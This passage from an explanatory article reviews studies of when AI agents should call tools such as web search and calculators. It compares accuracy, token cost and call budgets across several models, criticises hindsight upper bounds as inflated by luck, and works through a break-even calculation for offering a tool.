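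A tool can also save tokens by reducing the number of requests an agent makes to the model. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) splits token use into the number of requests and the tokens per request, and compares MCP tools with a command line that offers the same functions. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Qwen3-14B needed 57.1 requests per task with MCP and 46.9 with the command line, at about 4,500 tokens per request in both cases. On some other tasks, MCP used fewer tokens. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested three web agents with and without tools. Only one needed fewer steps with tools, and token use generally rose. The agent with a very large tool library needed more steps, partly because searching for tools and inspecting them took steps.

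Most of the delay comes from slow tools and the model's extra turns, and little of it comes from connecting to a tool. Varshney found that when a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel to the server and back, connecting takes 230 milliseconds with the older version of MCP and 122 with the 2026 version. The new version also lets the harness store the tool list and skip most of this exchange on later connections. This saves time but not tokens, because the harness still has to put the tool definitions in the context.

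### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues add a third concept, affordability, to need and utility. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and a call is worth making only if its expected utility exceeds its cost. If the budget allows at most K calls, the best choice is to use them on the tasks with the largest positive utility.

They tested six open models and GPT-5.5 on three tasks with web search and three with a calculator. The table gives factual accuracy for the 500 entity descriptions and, in brackets, the share of tasks on which the model searched.

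| Model | No search | Forced search | Model chooses | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
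| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, its searches cost $0.94, apparently out of $5.80 for the whole set of descriptions. The fees were small, but the searches did not measurably raise the average score.

GPT-OSS-120B gained much more per search from the searches it chose to make than from those it was forced to make. Searching on the 30% of entities it chose raised its average score by 0.11, or about 0.37 per search. Forcing it to search on the other 70% added only 0.04, or about 0.06 per search. If each search costs 1 cent, the forced searches are worth their cost only if turning a completely wrong description into a completely right one is worth at least about 18 cents.

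A search can make an answer less accurate by returning pages about the wrong subject. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim it made was correct. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club known as the Sky Blues, and wrote about football instead. Only 58% of its claims were correct.

Results on the other five tasks varied widely, as scores for two of the models show.

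| Task | GPT-OSS: no tool | GPT-OSS: forced | GPT-OSS: chooses | GPT-5.5: no tool | GPT-5.5: forced | GPT-5.5: chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' questions, search | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Short factual questions, search | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| School problems with large numbers, calculator | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Products of several numbers, calculator | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
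| Squares of numbers up to 40 digits, calculator | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forced search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 8 points on the 314 short factual questions but doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference on these questions is about 3 points, so GPT-5.5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 512-token response limit may have cut some answers short. GPT-5.5's score did not drop when it could choose whether to search.

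The calculator was free, but forcing a model to use it on the school problems lowered the scores of six of the seven models. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.18 to 0.02, because it corrected 10 wrong answers but got 219 wrong that had been correct. Forced calls raised five of the seven models to at least 0.95 on the squares, where most models failed almost completely without a calculator.

### Perfect hindsight counts luck as a benefit

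The hindsight policy chooses after both results are known, so no real agent could match its scores. Wu and colleagues call it an upper bound. Its scores also exaggerate how much an agent could gain by choosing better.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the tool. If it tries once each way, both attempts fail a quarter of the time. The hindsight policy therefore scores 75%, even though the tool does nothing. If the model's chance of success is p, this method inflates the score by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%.

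The same thing happens in the earlier invented test of 500 tasks. The model solved 420 without the tool. With the tool, it solved 20 of the 80 it had missed, so the hindsight policy would solve 440. A second run without the tool solved 22 of those 80, so choosing the better of the two no-tool runs for each task would solve 442.

With graded scores, the hindsight average equals the midpoint of the two conditions' averages plus half the average gap between the two scores on each task. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 and 0.86 in the two conditions and 0.94 in hindsight, which implies an average gap of about 0.17 per entity. If two runs without search differed by that much, the better score for each entity would also average almost 0.94. Repeating the no-search condition would show how much of the gap is noise.

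Noise probably matters less for the open models, which ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable. Some noise remains because GPT-4o extracted the claims from each description and checked them by searching the web, and its judgments can vary. That noise also affects the shares of GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions that search improved or made worse. Because the descriptions were sorted by the same scores that served as the baseline, regression to the mean may account for part of both shares.

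A fairer test uses one set of runs to choose whether to use the tool, then scores that choice on fresh runs. In the example of the useless tool, this would give the correct score of 50%.

### Spending a limited number of calls

If an agent can make only K calls, it matters which tasks it uses them on. Suppose K is 2 and five questions arrive in order, on which a search would change the score by +0.1, −0.2, +0.8, 0 and +0.5. Searching on the third and fifth gives the largest total gain, 1.3. A model that searches at every opportunity uses both calls on the first two questions and loses 0.1.

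Wu and colleagues gave models a budget of $10,000 and varied the price of a search so that the budget covered one search each for between 1% and 100% of the entities. The prompt stated the price, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made. When it also stated how many searches were left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. When models had to work out how many were left themselves, none kept to the budget. A developer who needs a firm limit should therefore have the harness enforce it.

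The researchers also compared the gain from each model's first K searches with the K largest gains. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they receive the questions one at a time, while the ideal policy is based on all the results, including the lucky ones. Random choice is a fairer baseline. The table gives scores when a model may search on at most 40% of the entities. The random figures are the no-search score plus 40% of the gain from forced search.

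| Model | Random choice | Model's own first searches | Need estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Llama and Gemma search on nearly everything, so their first 200 searches work about as well as a random 200. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B do better than chance at choosing when to search.

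The last column comes from a small classifier that predicts the need for a search from a model's hidden state, similar to the probes other researchers have used to stop unnecessary calls. It ranks the questions by predicted need and allows searches on those at the top. Compared with choosing questions at random, this adds 3 to 5 points for five of the models and nothing for Mistral.

The team also trained classifiers to predict utility directly, but these were less accurate than the classifiers for need. Over the six open models and three search tasks, the average AUROC was 0.68 for need and 0.63 for utility, where 0.5 is random guessing. When the team added a description of the tool, the average for utility fell to 0.61.

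Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool, whose results are hard to predict from the model's hidden state. Utility is also harder to learn because it is one score minus another, so noise in either score makes the training labels less reliable.

Predicted need is a poor basis for deciding when to call a tool if the tool itself lowers the score. On real users' questions, forced search lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score. With no limit on calls, the need estimator increased the model's searches from 38% to 68% of the questions, and the model's score fell from 0.57 to 0.50. On school problems with large numbers, the estimator raised Mistral's calculator use from 5% to 43% and lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43.

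### Removing tools from an agent

A developer can also ask whether an agent needs a particular tool at all. *Eta Given Delta* defines the marginal utility of a single call as:

chance of solving the task given all calls up to and including this one − chance given only the calls before it

One could measure this difference by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after the call. To save computation, the researchers instead had GPT-5.4 read the run and judge whether each call had raised the chance of success. They counted a tool as useful if more than half of its calls received a positive label.

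They checked these labels against the test described earlier, in which they removed tools from a coding agent and gave each variant the same 25 software faults. The table adds results for a second model and counts only calls to the three tools under study.

| Tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex: solved | GPT-5.3-Codex: calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro: solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, team chat and planner | 8 | 204 | 9 | 104 |
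| Logs only | 9 | 87 | 9 | 43 |
| None of the three | 6 | – | 5 | – |

Removing the chat and planner cut the number of calls by more than half, with no sign of lost accuracy in this small test. The evidence that the logs help is limited. Gemini solved four fewer tasks without them, and even if those were the only results that changed, chance would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. However, the researchers report consistent scores across two runs of each set, and both models did worse without the logs, which makes a real benefit more likely.

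They also report that tool efficiency, the share of calls judged useful, rose from 0.36 to 0.72 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.59 for Gemini. Most of this rise follows automatically from removing the worst-rated tools. The share of log calls that the judge rated useful hardly changed, going from 66% to 67% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 55% to 53% for Gemini.

Counting useful calls also ignores how useful each one was. A single call that reveals the fault could outweigh many wasted ones. The judge gave a positive label to only 23 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 76 planner calls, so the planner counted as useless, however much those 23 calls helped.

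The experiment removed the chat and planner together, so it can't show what either contributed alone. Removing one tool at a time would show this, but the results can mislead when tools overlap. If an agent has two search engines that find the same pages, removing either one makes no difference, but removing both could ruin its results. After removing a tool, a developer should therefore retest the remaining ones before removing another.

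### A break-even calculation

Let V be the value of a right answer compared with a wrong one, g the gain in accuracy from offering the tool, and c the average extra cost per request from the user. The tool is worth offering if:

V × g > c, or equivalently g > c / V

In this invented example, a right answer is worth $0.50, and offering web search raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. The gain is worth 0.04 × $0.50 = $0.02 per request. The model searches on 40% of requests, and input tokens cost $3 per million.

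| Cost | Amount | Share of requests | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the definition, 1,000 tokens | $0.003 | 100% | $0.0030 |
| Search fee | $0.010 | 40% | $0.0040 |
| Reading the results, 3,000 tokens | $0.009 | 40% | $0.0036 |
| Reading the earlier context again, 2,000 tokens | $0.006 | 40% | $0.0024 |
| Five seconds of waiting, at $0.001 per second | $0.005 | 40% | $0.0020 |
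| Total | | | $0.0150 |

Search is worth offering because its net benefit is half a cent per request. It adds $0.015 to the cost of a request, and a right answer is worth $0.50, so it breaks even if it raises accuracy by 0.015 / 0.50 = 3 percentage points. If a right answer were worth only $0.10, search would have to raise accuracy by 15 points to break even.

Better choices about when to search can matter more than cheaper tokens. Suppose half of the searches are on hard questions, where they correct 25% of the answers, and half are on easy ones, where they turn 5% of the answers from right to wrong. Each group makes up 20% of all requests, so the overall gain is 5 − 1 = 4 points, as before. If the model stopped searching on the easy questions, the gain would rise to 5 points and the cost would fall to $0.009 per request. The net benefit per request would more than triple, from $0.005 to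 $0.016.

The rule assumes that an induced error costs as much as a repair is worth. If each induced error instead costs $1.50, perhaps because a user acts on it, the original pattern of searches is worth 0.05 × $0.50 − 0.01 × $1.50 = $0.01 per request. The searches cost $0.015 per request, so the tool is no longer worth offering, although it still raises accuracy by 4 points.

The measured gain is also uncertain. Suppose the 95% interval for the 4-point gain runs from 1 to 7 points. If every error again costs $0.50, the net result could range from a loss of 1 cent to a profit of 2 cents per request. A developer who handles a thousand requests a month might accept that uncertainty, because at most about $20 is at stake. At ten million requests a month, the range runs from a loss of $100,000 to a profit of $200,000, which would easily justify a larger test.
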